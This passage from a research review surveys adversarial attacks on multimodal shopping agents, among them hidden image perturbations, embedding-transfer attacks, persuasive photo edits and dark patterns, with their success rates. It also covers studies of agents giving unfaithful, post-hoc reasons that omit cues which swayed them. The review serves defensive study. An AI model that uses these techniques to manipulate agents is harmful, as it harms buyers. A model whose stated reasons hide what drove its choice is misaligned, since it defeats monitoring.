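- The budget was 16/255, twice PRAC's. At 8/255, the rate on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 73.2%.
- The headline covers page arrangements that WebMirage had used during optimisation. On new ones the rate fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the type of site and the model. In a controlled test on retail pages with new rivals and three changes of position, it was 80.0%.
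- The models are older open ones, such as LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-Vision and Qwen2-VL.

When WebMirage was applied to a product that was visible but irrelevant to the user's request, agents chose that product in only about 2% to 3% of cases. The perturbation gave the product an advantage mainly over others that could also satisfy the request. If a model treats a product above the user's price limit as irrelevant, the attack's success rate on such a product might be far below 91.9%.

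PRAC's lead of 22.6 percentage points over a direct attack on the output may be partly due to the choice of words, rather than to attention being a better target. In Seip and Hein's comparison, the direct attack targeted the model's written reasoning, a long text of the kind that made optimisation difficult for Han and colleagues. WebMirage gained 21.5 percentage points by switching from the full text to the command. PRAC also concentrates on selected words, and without that selection its rate in the smaller 12-picture test fell from 98.6% to 86.0%. Neither study compares PRAC with WebMirage directly.

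### Changing what the product seems to be

Other attacks try to make the model misinterpret a picture. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites. The attacker tries either to mislead the agent about a product's colour, material or price, or to make it take an action, such as adding the product to the basket. The attacker alters one picture, which covers less than 5% of the page, by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. Success rates reached 67%, and some of the agents tested ran on GPT-4o.

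An attacker can't inspect GPT-4o, but may be able to inspect another part of the agent. Some agents use a separate captioning model to describe each picture before the main model chooses an action. Such components often run on the user's own computer, and a seller can compute a perturbation against an open one. If the captioner then misdescribes an espresso machine, GPT-4o receives the false description as ordinary text. In an example from Wu and colleagues, if 80% of the captions carry the attacker's message and the main model acts on half of those, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

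For agents without an open component, Wu and colleagues compute the perturbation on several CLIP encoders. They move the picture's embedding towards that of a text that suits the attacker and hope the agent's model will interpret the picture the same way.

*TRAP* (2025) also changes a picture's embedding, but then has an image generator redraw the picture to match. The method doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so the result can look noticeably different from the original. The paper acknowledges that it tested only open models in artificial choice tasks, and that the method assumes the agent relies on CLIP-like similarity between images and text. According to Seip and Hein, the original test was also easier than a shop page. The model saw four pictures in a strip, with rivals generated from the same description as the target, and answered with a letter from A to D.

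In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) combine an altered picture with a rewritten product description. To alter the picture, they sample 12 of 19 encoders from CLIP and related families at each step, and average over random crops so that the perturbation survives resizing. They found that the most effective target text was "Best" followed by the product category, with "Skip this" as the text to move away from.

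In their shopping test, with eight products per page, most of the effect came from the text. GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's product in 67 of 100 rounds when the attack changed only the description, and in 71 when it changed the picture too, a difference that could easily be chance. For Qwen2.5-VL, changing the picture too raised the rate from 33% to 41%, which could also be chance.

To test the image's effect separately, Jiang and colleagues used the perturbation to insert a popular search term, such as "marble table", without changing the description. GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 6.5% to 25.3%. The researchers had used another Qwen2.5-VL model to choose effective target words for their main attack, so they knew more about that family than about GPT-4.1.

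The same technique had a much larger effect on how models described pictures. GPT-4.1 gave the description the attacker intended in 62.5% of attempts, for example calling a cat a dog. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that changing what a model sees in a picture is considerably easier than changing what it buys. On a shop page, the model also has titles, descriptions and rival products to consider. Evidence that an attack changes a model's perception is therefore weak evidence that it will change a purchase.

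### Edits that anyone can see

A seller can also influence the choice by taking a better photograph. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, tested this by instructing an image generator to make product photographs more appealing without changing the product. Typical edits moved the product from a plain background into a home, improved the lighting or added a person using the product. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between the original and edited versions, shown side by side.

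A single edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, across products, houses, hotels and job candidates. Two of the three methods for refining the edits over several rounds often added another 10 to 30 points. Gemini 3 Flash judged the pictures during refinement, but the effects also held for other companies' models. Visible improvements seem to transfer between models much more readily than hidden perturbations.

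People also tended to prefer the edited pictures. In experiments with 154 participants, the originals won about 30% of their comparisons, while the refined versions won 62% to 68%. Some edits added useful information, such as a view of the inside of a product. A model that chooses the edited picture is therefore not necessarily malfunctioning. The models were given only the pictures and a short instruction, so the test can't show whether an attractive photograph would outweigh a price.

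In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and changed the appearance of the first item but not its text. Across four agents, a strongly coloured background raised the item's click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Larger cards (the boxes that hold an item's picture and text) also attracted more clicks. Position had a large effect too. OpenAI's agent clicked the item in 36% of runs on the original page, 50% with an orange background, and 5.5% when the item was in a sidebar. The shop, not the seller, usually controls these features, although a seller may be able to pay for a better position.

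Blurring the photograph rarely reduced clicks, but blurring the whole card, including its text, reduced them substantially. Yu and colleagues infer that agents rely heavily on the text when they choose what to click. This makes the success of hidden perturbations more surprising, because PRAC and WebMirage seem to give a photograph an influence that it normally lacks.

Visible text in an image can also influence an agent, though Seip and Hein found it much weaker than PRAC. Adding the words "Choose this product" to the image raised the average selection rate across their four open models to 35.5%.

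### Why results on newer models conflict

The following table shows how often agents chose the attacker's product when the attacker changed only the picture and had no access to the model that made the choice.

| Study and attack | Model that chose | Unaltered picture (%) | Altered picture (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qian and Kang, PriceBlind | GPT-4o | 2 | 41 |
| Qian and Kang, PriceBlind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 39 |
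| Qian and Kang, PriceBlind | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 35 |
| Jiang and colleagues, search term in the picture | GPT-4.1 | 12 | 19 |
| Jiang and colleagues, search term in the picture | Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 25 |
| Seip and Hein, PRAC computed on three open models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21 | 25 |
| Seip and Hein, PRAC computed on three open models | GPT-5.4-nano | 21 | 18 |
| Seip and Hein, rerun of the CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues | Four open models | 21 | 20 |
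| Seip and Hein, rerun of *TRAP* | Four open models | 21 | 18 |

PriceBlind moved three commercial models from 2024 by more than 30 percentage points. PRAC had almost no effect on two newer models. With other instructions to the agent, its rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were 1 to 3 points above the clean rate, and its rates on GPT-5.4-nano were 3 to 4 points below it. The tests differ in too many ways to show that newer models resist these attacks better.

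The most important difference is price. Seip and Hein left prices out of their main shop so that agents wouldn't just pick the cheapest product. All five products satisfy a request such as "buy a T-shirt", so an agent that picks the attacker's product has broken no instruction. The 83.7% on open models therefore doesn't measure how often PRAC would make an agent exceed a price limit.

The absence of prices should make the attack easier, so the failure on GPT-5.4-nano is more surprising. PriceBlind multiplied GPT-4o's odds of choosing the expensive item by about 34, raising the rate from 2% to 41%. If a perturbation multiplied the odds by the same amount for a product with a one-in-five chance of being chosen, the agent would choose it about 89% of the time, which is far more often than PRAC achieved on either commercial model.

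However, the two results are compatible if PriceBlind mainly disrupts closed models' price comparison, so that they guess between the two items, rather than attracting them to the expensive one. This confusion would go unnoticed in PRAC's shop, where the task involves no price comparison and guessing selects any given item one time in five.

PriceBlind also has the advantage of a known layout, while PRAC's perturbation has to work at five positions among unknown rival products. Han and colleagues found that layout can matter when they adapted Wu and colleagues' attack, which optimises the picture on a single screenshot. Its success rate was 8% to 20% on pages seen during optimisation and 0% to 5.5% on rearranged pages.

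The attacks also target different parts of a model. PriceBlind's decoupling loss works on image embeddings, which may be similar across models. PRAC works on attention inside particular language models, and there is no obvious reason for its perturbation to affect GPT-5.4-nano, whose design OpenAI has not published. Seip and Hein also chose two of the smallest commercial models, because the open models they had used were small. Their results may not apply to the larger models sold for demanding tasks.

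#### Do embedding attacks still work?

Seip and Hein reran two attacks on CLIP embeddings, and neither raised the selection rate above the 20.7% measured on clean pages. The method of Wu and colleagues gave 19.7%, and *TRAP* gave 17.6%. Seip and Hein conclude that CLIP embeddings do not transfer to the four open models. For *TRAP*, they offer a simpler explanation, that its redrawn pictures often looked unnatural and so made the products less appealing.

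Jiang and colleagues also found the CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues weak. It raised GPT-4.1's selection rate by about one percentage point and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' own attack, which used many more encoders, changed the choices of both models. The failed reruns may therefore reflect the limits of attacking four CLIP encoders rather than of attacking embeddings in general. Seip and Hein's rerun also moved pictures towards phrases such as "well-designed T-Shirt". A model might have picked up that message, but the message might have been too weak to change its choice.

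In the watch test by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, an embedding attack changed the advice of newer commercial models, which is further evidence that such models are not generally immune. But advising on two products is a simpler task than choosing from a page of listings.

#### LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) compared an older open model, LLaVA-1.5, with a newer one, Qwen2.5-VL, in the same simulated shop. The agents received requests such as "buy a sweater", and the attacked picture showed a different product. Two of the attacks used full access to the model, and the third used only four CLIP encoders. With a budget of 16/255, the reported success rates were 53%, 54% and 67% on LLaVA-1.5, and 7%, 8% and 16% on Qwen2.5-VL.

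These figures are 100 minus the percentage of correct purchases, so they include ordinary mistakes. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5 bought the wrong product or none in about 10% of runs, and Qwen2.5-VL did so in about 2%. After subtracting these errors, the effect is still much larger for LLaVA-1.5 (43 to 57 percentage points) than for Qwen2.5-VL (5 to 14).

The image encoder probably explains part of it. LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder for 336-by-336-pixel images, one of the four encoders used in the CLIP attack. The attacker therefore had full access to LLaVA's image encoder, even though the attack counts as a transfer attack. Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained its encoder separately, so the attack had to carry over to a different network.

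The two attacks with full access did worse than the CLIP attack on both models. An attacker with full access should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so these two were probably far from the strongest possible. Their low success rates on Qwen2.5-VL are evidence that it resists simple attacks, but little evidence that it would resist better ones.

Stronger attacks have succeeded against Qwen models released both before and after Qwen2.5-VL. WebMirage reached 92.5% on Qwen2-VL. PRAC exceeded 80% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL under every set of instructions, with half the pixel budget that Paredes La Torre used. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B it averaged 66.6%, compared with about 24% on clean pages. PRAC could target only a quarter of that model's layers, because the rest don't use standard attention. Using a newer open model therefore doesn't by itself protect an agent from an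 attacker who has access to the model.

There is too little evidence to say whether newer closed models are safer. The most recent ones in these tests of hidden perturbations are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and several newer models have been released since. PRAC's failure on two small models is a reason to doubt transfer, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on the larger models available in late 2026.

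Agents built on open models face a more immediate risk, because many developers start from such a model and train it further. Seip and Hein tried pictures optimised for the original Qwen3-VL on three models that others had developed from it. Two of them chose the attacker's product almost as often as the original model did, at 93% and 94% when the agent wrote out its reasoning. The third, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, chose it 58% of the time. WebMirage found a similar pattern, with success rates of 81% to 94% on closely related models but only 5% to 24% across model families. A seller may therefore be able to attack an agent without having its exact model, if it can guess which open model the developer started from.

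## What agents say when they buy the wrong product

An agent that buys the wrong product often leaves a reason for the purchase in its log. Qian and Kang read logs from successful PriceBlind attacks and sorted the reasons into three patterns:

- In 45% of the logs, the agent acknowledged the high price but presented the product as good value.
- In 30%, it ignored the price and called the product basic.
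- In 25%, it gave the expensive product the price of a neighbouring one.

Agents write similar things on pages that nobody has attacked, so the wording alone is a poor sign of an attack. It also doesn't reliably show which mistake the agent made.

### The three patterns

In the example of the first pattern, the user asked for the cheapest item. The agent states that the item it chose costs $499 and adds that "it looks like the basic option or a better-value package". A $499 machine can be good value without being the cheapest. According to this explanation, the agent read the price correctly but gave more weight to something else.

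The sentence shows that the model had the figure when it wrote the sentence, but not that it compared the figure with the other price, which the sentence leaves out. An agent that had misread $39 as $3,900 could have written the same words, and its error would then have been in reading the price.

How wrong this reason is also depends on the request. In a side test, Qian and Kang found that PriceBlind succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict $50 limit, 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly" and 95% when the user wanted "the best deal". Good value is at least a relevant reason for choosing an item in the last two cases.

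In the second pattern, the agent's explanation omits the price. Asked for the cheapest item, the agent clicked the expensive one and wrote "This looks like the most basic model." Qian and Kang conclude that it ignored the price text, but the omission does not show that. The model may have failed to make out the digits, read them but given them little weight, or compared the two prices incorrectly.

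Both examples call the product basic. The main difference is that only one gives the price. If the second agent had added "at $499", its log would probably have been counted under the first pattern. Some of the split between the two patterns may therefore reflect how much an agent writes rather than what went wrong.

The third pattern is a misplacement, though the paper quotes no log of one. The agent's choice follows from what it states, since buying the espresso machine would be correct if it cost $39. But a log can't show whether the agent mixed up the prices before it chose. It could have chosen the espresso machine for another reason, then stated the wrong price because that price fits the request. Comparing page layouts might help distinguish these cases, because prices should be easier to mix up in some layouts than in others. E-ShopBench has 80 list pages, 80 grid pages and 40 product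 detail pages, but the paper doesn't break the patterns down by layout.

Qian and Kang's main explanation is that the model reads the price correctly and then gives the picture priority. If the agents' statements are taken at face value, the first pattern matches this explanation, the second is compatible with it, and the third contradicts it. Qian and Kang treat all three as symptoms of a disrupted link between price and value, not as proof of a mechanism. But their names for the patterns, "Visual-Semantic Overriding", "Numerical Blindness" and "Layout Hallucination", each suggest a cause that the text of a log can't establish.

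Qian and Kang don't report whether the agents wrote these reasons before or after they clicked. They call the logs chain of thought, which models normally write before they act, but describe the explanations in them as post-hoc rationalisations.

### How reliable the shares are

Qian and Kang describe this part of their work as "supplementary" and "non-systematic". They do not report how many logs they read, how they selected them or which agents produced them. They also give no written rules for assigning a log to a pattern and do not mention a second reader who checked the assignments.

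The number of logs matters a great deal. PriceBlind succeeded on 82% of 200 pages with Mobile-Agent-v2, so a single pass through the benchmark gives at most 164 logs for that agent. Suppose they read 40, chosen at random. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* logs is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.15

The true share of the first pattern could then be from about 30% to 60%. The margin of error would be 22 points with 20 logs, the smallest number that gives exactly these three percentages, and 8 points with 164 logs.

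Even the ranking of the patterns is uncertain. The shares correspond to 18, 12 and 10 of the 40 logs. If the first two patterns were equally common, a gap of six or more logs would still arise by chance about 36% of the time. A second reader could also reverse their order by moving four borderline logs from the first pattern to the second, which would change the shares from 45% and 30% to 35% and 40%.

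These calculations assume that the researchers chose the logs at random. If they picked logs that seemed especially clear or striking, the shares could be off by more, and there would be no way to calculate by how much.

The three shares add up to 100%, but nearly any set of logs would fit these categories, because a reason for buying a $499 item can only state the right price, a wrong price or no price. It would be more informative to know how often agents admitted buying the more expensive item or gave a reason unrelated to price, such as a high rating. The paper reports no such cases, but without coding rules we can't tell whether there were none or whether they were counted in one of the three groups.

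### Reasons on pages without an attack

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents justify ordinary choices. They built copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites and collected 427 completed runs from four agents, including ones based on GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. In most runs, the prompt described something the user cared about, such as frugality or tradition. Some pages carried promotional badges, but nobody had tampered with the pictures.

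When agents bought headphones for a frugal user, they consistently chose the first item with a discount badge and described it as the frugal option, even though comparable headphones without a badge cost less. One agent noted that a pair had dropped from $107.99 to $89.99 and called it a good option given the discount. This closely resembles PriceBlind's first pattern, in which the agent states the price correctly but presents a more expensive product as good value.

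The agents may not have looked at the cheaper headphones at all, although their wording suggests that they weighed the options badly. When the prompt named one of the user's values, GPT-4o finished the task in an average of 2.6 steps with promotional badges on the page and 5.9 without them. An agent that stops at the first discount can describe its choice as good value without having compared it with any other product.

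Agents also used similar language when they made sensible choices. When the prompt didn't mention the user's values, they justified products with phrases such as "this seems affordable", and the products usually were affordable. All the milk and headphones they chose in these runs were among the cheapest 40% on offer.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured what drives such choices without relying on the stated reasons. They gave 17 models text-only pages for two products, asked them to put the better one in the basket, and varied the prices, the ratings and short recommendations such as "This product is a best seller!". For 13 of the models, being cheaper raised a product's chance of selection by 15 to 34 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to price, but was 89 percentage points more likely to choose the product it had viewed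 first. If that model wrote that it chose a product for its price, the reason would sound plausible but would probably be unfaithful.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read the agents' thoughts and notes and record which factors they mentioned. Agents generally mentioned the factors that the experiments had shown to matter, so their stated reasons are at least somewhat related to their choices. But the experiments also suggested that models consider ratings first, then price, then recommendations, and this order was hard to find in what the agents wrote. GPT-4o put many reasons under "other", which Cherep and colleagues think may mean it misread some of them.

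The agents' instructions probably affected the counts too. Agents had to note all the information they might need from each page, and in the log printed in the paper, the agent lists the price, the rating and even the stock number. Under such instructions, an agent will often mention the price whether or not it affects the choice. Without them, it may use the price and never mention it.

### Do agents notice manipulative designs?

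Shopping sites have long used dark patterns, page designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. Examples include pre-ticked boxes, false countdowns and items in the basket that the shopper never added. Some studies of how agents handle these designs record whether the agent mentions the trick.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 websites that each contained one dark pattern. Most agents acknowledged the trick in their reasoning on three or four sites, and none did so on more than six. Yet all six avoided several kinds of trick, including false urgency and attempts to shame the user. On a page with emotionally manipulative wording, GPT-4o avoided the trick and explained only that it was "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". An agent's failure to mention a trick therefore doesn't show that it fell for it.

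Agents also mentioned problems without acting on them. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and left it ticked. One wrote in its log that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went on to the checkout.

Tang and colleagues describe their coding in more detail than Qian and Kang do. Two of them independently coded 20% of the logs, settled their differences and used the resulting rules for the rest. They don't report how often the two coders initially agreed. Most agents in their study wrote their reasons before the browser carried out each action, but OpenAI's Operator gave its reasons only when asked after the task, so its answers are not directly comparable with the others.

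The closest match to PriceBlind's patterns comes from Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, a test with 700 tasks on pages with dark patterns. They identify three common kinds of reasoning in failed runs:

- The agent overlooks the trick or its effect, for example a donation that the site has added to the basket.
- It trusts what the page claims.
- It reasons badly, sometimes after recognising the trick.

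Two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page showed one as reduced from a crossed-out price of $1,669.99. The agent stated both current prices correctly and chose the "reduced" one as better value. Its language was much the same as that produced by PriceBlind's altered photograph.

The mix of reasons can change with the agent's instructions. When Cuvin and colleagues warned agents about dark patterns, or had a second model point them out, bad reasoning became the most common type of remaining failure. If PriceBlind's patterns shift in the same way, shares measured under one prompt would be weak evidence about an agent that runs under another.

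Longer reasoning did not make agents safer in this test. With a 256-token reasoning limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed a pop-up for "Air Fryer B" as marketing and bought a different model. With a limit of 16,000, it closed the pop-up but later wrote that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B. Across the 600 tasks on pages generated for the test, the dark pattern's success rate rose from 38% to 71% as the limit increased, so a longer log doesn't necessarily reflect a more careful choice.

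Agents can also overlook numbers when no photograph has been altered. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the checkout total to 120% of the correct amount. GPT-5.1 went ahead every time it reached the checkout, although its instructions told it to check that the total matched the items, shipping, taxes and discounts. It did so whether it received only a screenshot or also a text version of the page. GPT-4o, with the same instructions, stopped in about 12% of cases. GPT-5.1 did much better when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount, so it could detect a large enough discrepancy. Apparent "numerical blindness" in a log can therefore be an ordinary failure to check.

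### Why the comparison needs clean pages

To treat a phrase as a sign of attack, we need to know how often agents use it when there is no attack. Suppose that one purchase in 100 involves a picture altered with PriceBlind, that the attack succeeds 82% of the time, and that the agent gives a "good value" reason in 45% of the successes. Among 10,000 purchases, about 37 would then involve both a successful attack and this reason. If agents also give the reason in 5% of ordinary purchases, that adds another 495, and only 7% of all purchases with the reason would involve an attack. If the ordinary rate is 0.5%, the share rises to 43%. The 45% that Qian and Kang report is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to judge how useful the phrase is as a warning.

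The phrase "the most basic model" also doesn't help a reader detect the mistake, because it may accurately describe the $39 coffee maker. To find the phrase suspicious, the reader must already know that the agent chose the more expensive one.

Wrong purchases on clean pages are the right comparison for testing whether a phrase distinguishes attacks from ordinary errors, but E-ShopBench offers very few. Mobile-Agent-v2 chose the expensive item on 4% of the unaltered pages, or about eight of them, so a single log would change a phrase's share by more than 12 percentage points. The visible "Best Deal" label and the pop-up would provide about 64 and 90 wrong purchases, respectively. If the same three patterns appeared there in similar proportions, they would have little to do with altered pixels in particular.

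Agents make errors on clean pages more often in some other tasks. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had agents choose a permission and checked whether they granted exactly the access the task required. On neutral pages, without an instruction to keep access to a minimum, two agents based on Qwen models chose wrongly in 18% and 28% of runs. The study didn't record the agents' reasons. Collecting them in a task like this would give researchers more ordinary errors to compare with those made under attack.

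### What a sound coding study would need

The study should run each agent on matched versions of the same page, with the original photograph, random noise of the same size, the PriceBlind version and a visible label. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for misleading charts. Each pair of pages differs only in the chart, while the task, available actions and scoring stay the same. The researchers should keep every log, including those from failed attacks. They should also ask for reasons the same way each time and record whether the agent wrote them before or after its command.

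The coding rules should begin with facts that two readers can easily check. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) suggests a similar separation of observation from interpretation for agents that look for dark patterns, though as a hypothesis. For a shopping log, readers could answer these questions:

- Does the text give a price for the chosen item, and is it correct?
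- Does it give the price of the other item, and is that correct?
- Does it state which item is cheaper?
- Does it mention the item's appearance?
- Does it call the item basic, discounted or good value?

Readers could answer yes to several questions about the same log, so they would not have to force "$499, but it looks basic" into a single category. They could add broader labels such as "weighing error" afterwards, with "other" and "unclear" as options. It would also help to develop the rules on one set of logs and count the patterns on another, because categories tend to fit the logs they were based on better than new ones.

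At least two people should code the logs without knowing which pages had an altered picture. The study should then report their agreement beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of logs on which the readers agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both readers assigned Qian and Kang's three patterns in the reported proportions, *C* would be 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25², or about 0.36. Agreement on 80% of the logs would then give a kappa of about 0.69. A language model could code a larger set of logs, as in the consumer-choice experiments, once the researchers had checked its labels against the human readers' labels.

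Measuring a share of 45% to within five points would take about 380 logs of wrong purchases. At PriceBlind's success rate on Mobile-Agent-v2, collecting that many would require attacking about 460 different pages, more than twice the 200 in E-ShopBench. Attacking the same 200 pages several times would be less informative, because an agent is likely to give similar reasons each time it sees the same products.

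## The view that the reasons are made up to fit the choice

On one view, the reasons agents give for a purchase are usually post-hoc rationalisations, so a log of them shows how well the agent can justify the purchase but little about what caused it. Coding these reasons more accurately would give a better count of what agents write, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons had anything to do with the purchase.

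The way models are trained makes this view plausible. A language model first learns to continue text as its training examples would, and later to write answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Graders can't see the computation behind a choice, so they can reward a plausible reason without being able to check that it is faithful. If a user asks for the cheapest coffee machine and the model writes "Click [17]", the natural continuation is that machine 17 is cheap, basic or good value. The model can write this whether it compared prices, favoured the top-left listing or responded to altered pixels, because the request and the click are the same in each case.

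A model may already favour a product when it starts to write its reasons, so having it write them before the click doesn't remove the problem. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked how probable 18 models found each answer as they reasoned in writing through multiple-choice questions. The answer a model ended up giving was often already the most probable before the first step or within the first few, and the later steps mostly reinforced it. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves more often than the others.

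An adversarial perturbation is harder for a model to report than a listing's position or a "Best Deal" label. A model could write that it chose the first item, but a perturbation has no ordinary name, and no buyer has ever given one as a reason. Even a model trained to report what influenced it would have no words for the pattern itself.

If this view is right, whether a model's stated reasons mention an influence should depend more on how sensible the influence sounds than on how strongly it affected the choice. Researchers can test this by introducing influences themselves.

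### Planting a cue and looking for it in the rationale

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave text-only models questions containing a cue that had no bearing on the right answer. In one version, the prompt included example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the rationales gave other reasons. Because the researchers knew what had shifted the answers, they could check the rationales against it, which isn't possible with an ordinary purchase log.

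Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to pictures. They took 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, such as a pillow in a red box or a desk in a blue box. From each they made two versions that differed only in a cue. In one version the cue favoured the correct answer, and in the other it favoured the wrong one. There were three cues in the text and three similar ones in the picture:

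- A hint, such as "According to me, the answer is (A)", written in the question or drawn on the picture.
- A mark, either asterisks around an option or a thicker box around an object.
- The order of the options in the text, or the left-right position of the objects in the picture.

A cue's effect is the accuracy gap, the model's accuracy when the cue helps minus its accuracy when the cue misleads. To rule out chance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

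χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs on which the model is right only when the cue helps, and *b* is the number on which it is right only when the cue misleads. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, χ² is 9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers analysed only cues with a statistically significant gap.

GPT-4.1 then sorted the rationales from the pairs on which the model had changed its answer in the cue's direction. It labeled a rationale "relied" if it named the cue as a factor in the answer, "discarded" if it mentioned the cue but gave it no role, and "unmentioned" if it left the cue out. Only "relied" rationales count as faithful, because the answer changed with the cue.

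This measure is somewhat too harsh because some answers change by chance, and a rationale that leaves out the cue is then correct. In the example with 20 and 5 pairs, about 5 of the 20 changes towards the cue could be due to chance if chance changes are equally common in both directions. But chance can't explain why rationales almost never mention a cue that has a clear effect.

The study found several such cues. In runs with example questions in the prompt, ordinary models and those that had learned to reason by imitating written examples acknowledged almost none of the cues, however large their effect. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, acknowledged far more. These were QVQ, OpenAI's o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Even they acknowledged cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and marks less often than hints. They hardly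 ever acknowledged the thickness of a box or an object's position.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found a similar pattern in newer models, with an important exception. They marked a wrong answer in pictures of coloured polygons and in recoloured photographs. When the four open models they tested followed the mark, the rationale mentioned it in 45 of 98 cases on polygons but in only 1 of 39 on photographs. InternVL3.5 mentioned it in 27 of 31 cases on polygons and in none of 12 on photographs. Models can therefore report a visual cue, but whether they do depends heavily on the kind of image.

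The mark alone misled Qwen2.5-VL on 44 of the 50 polygon pictures. When the text also contained a misleading hint, the model chose the wrong answer on 49. Its rationale mentioned only the text in 35 of those cases, only the picture in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. Someone reading these rationales would often find one true influence and miss the other.

### Bird backgrounds and hair colour

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested associations that models had picked up in training. In one task, models decided whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird, with some of the birds shown against the wrong background. In the other, they decided whether a celebrity had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in that dataset, so a model that relies on gender does worse on blond men and on women with other hair colours.

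The table gives the results for four of the twelve models:

| Model | Cue | Accuracy when the cue helps (%) | Accuracy when it misleads (%) | Rationales that admit the cue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Background | 98 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gender | 92 | 82 | 0 |
| QVQ-72B | Background | 96 | 62 | 88 |
| QVQ-72B | Gender | 93 | 85 | 1 |
| o4-mini | Background | 96 | 85 | 87 |
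| o4-mini | Gender | 93 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Background | 97 | 90 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender | 92 | 87 | 0 |

The twelve models' explanations mentioned using the background at rates from 41% to 94%. The rate for gender was zero for eleven models and 1% for QVQ.

Background usually had the larger effect, which could explain part of the difference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only seven points when the background was misleading, and 70% of its rationales cited the background. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost ten points on gender, and none of its rationales cited gender. These pictures did not come in matched pairs, so the study can't show that gender decided any particular answer. A rationale that cites only the visible hair may often be accurate.

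Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue they relied on if it sounds like a reasonable basis for the answer. For example, water in the background is fair evidence that a bird is a water bird, but gender is a poor reason for calling someone blond. Another explanation is that models leave out cues they don't clearly detect. The box-thickness result fits both explanations, because a slightly thicker line is both easy to miss and a strange reason to give. The gender result favours the first, since many rationales mentioned the person's gender without giving it as a reason for the answer. The researchers call the first explanation a hypothesis and say they have no theory of why models cite some cues more than others.

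An agent that makes up reasons to fit its choice would be unlikely to mention a perturbation in the product picture, because the pattern is nearly invisible and is not a sensible reason to buy a coffee machine.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong answer

Some rationales show the cue's influence without mentioning it. In one example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, the model wrote that a refrigerator "appears smaller and more distant compared to the door" and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The researchers call this inconsistent reasoning, in which the steps support the right answer but the model suddenly gives the wrong one. Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so it could alert someone monitoring an agent to interference, even if they didn't know what to look for.

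In a shopping log, the equivalent would be "The machines cost $499, $39 and $64, so click 17", where 17 is the $499 machine. The log wouldn't show the cause, but a reader could easily spot the contradiction. Balasubramanian and colleagues haven't yet shown that such contradictions work as a warning in practice.

It appeared much less often with visual cues. The study doesn't explain why, but the timing of the cue's effect may matter. A hint in the text doesn't change the picture, so the model can describe the scene correctly, reason towards the right answer and then switch to the hinted one. A visual cue may change how the model describes the scene. If a thicker box makes the desk seem closer, the model may begin by writing that the desk is in front, and the rest of its reasoning then fits the wrong answer.

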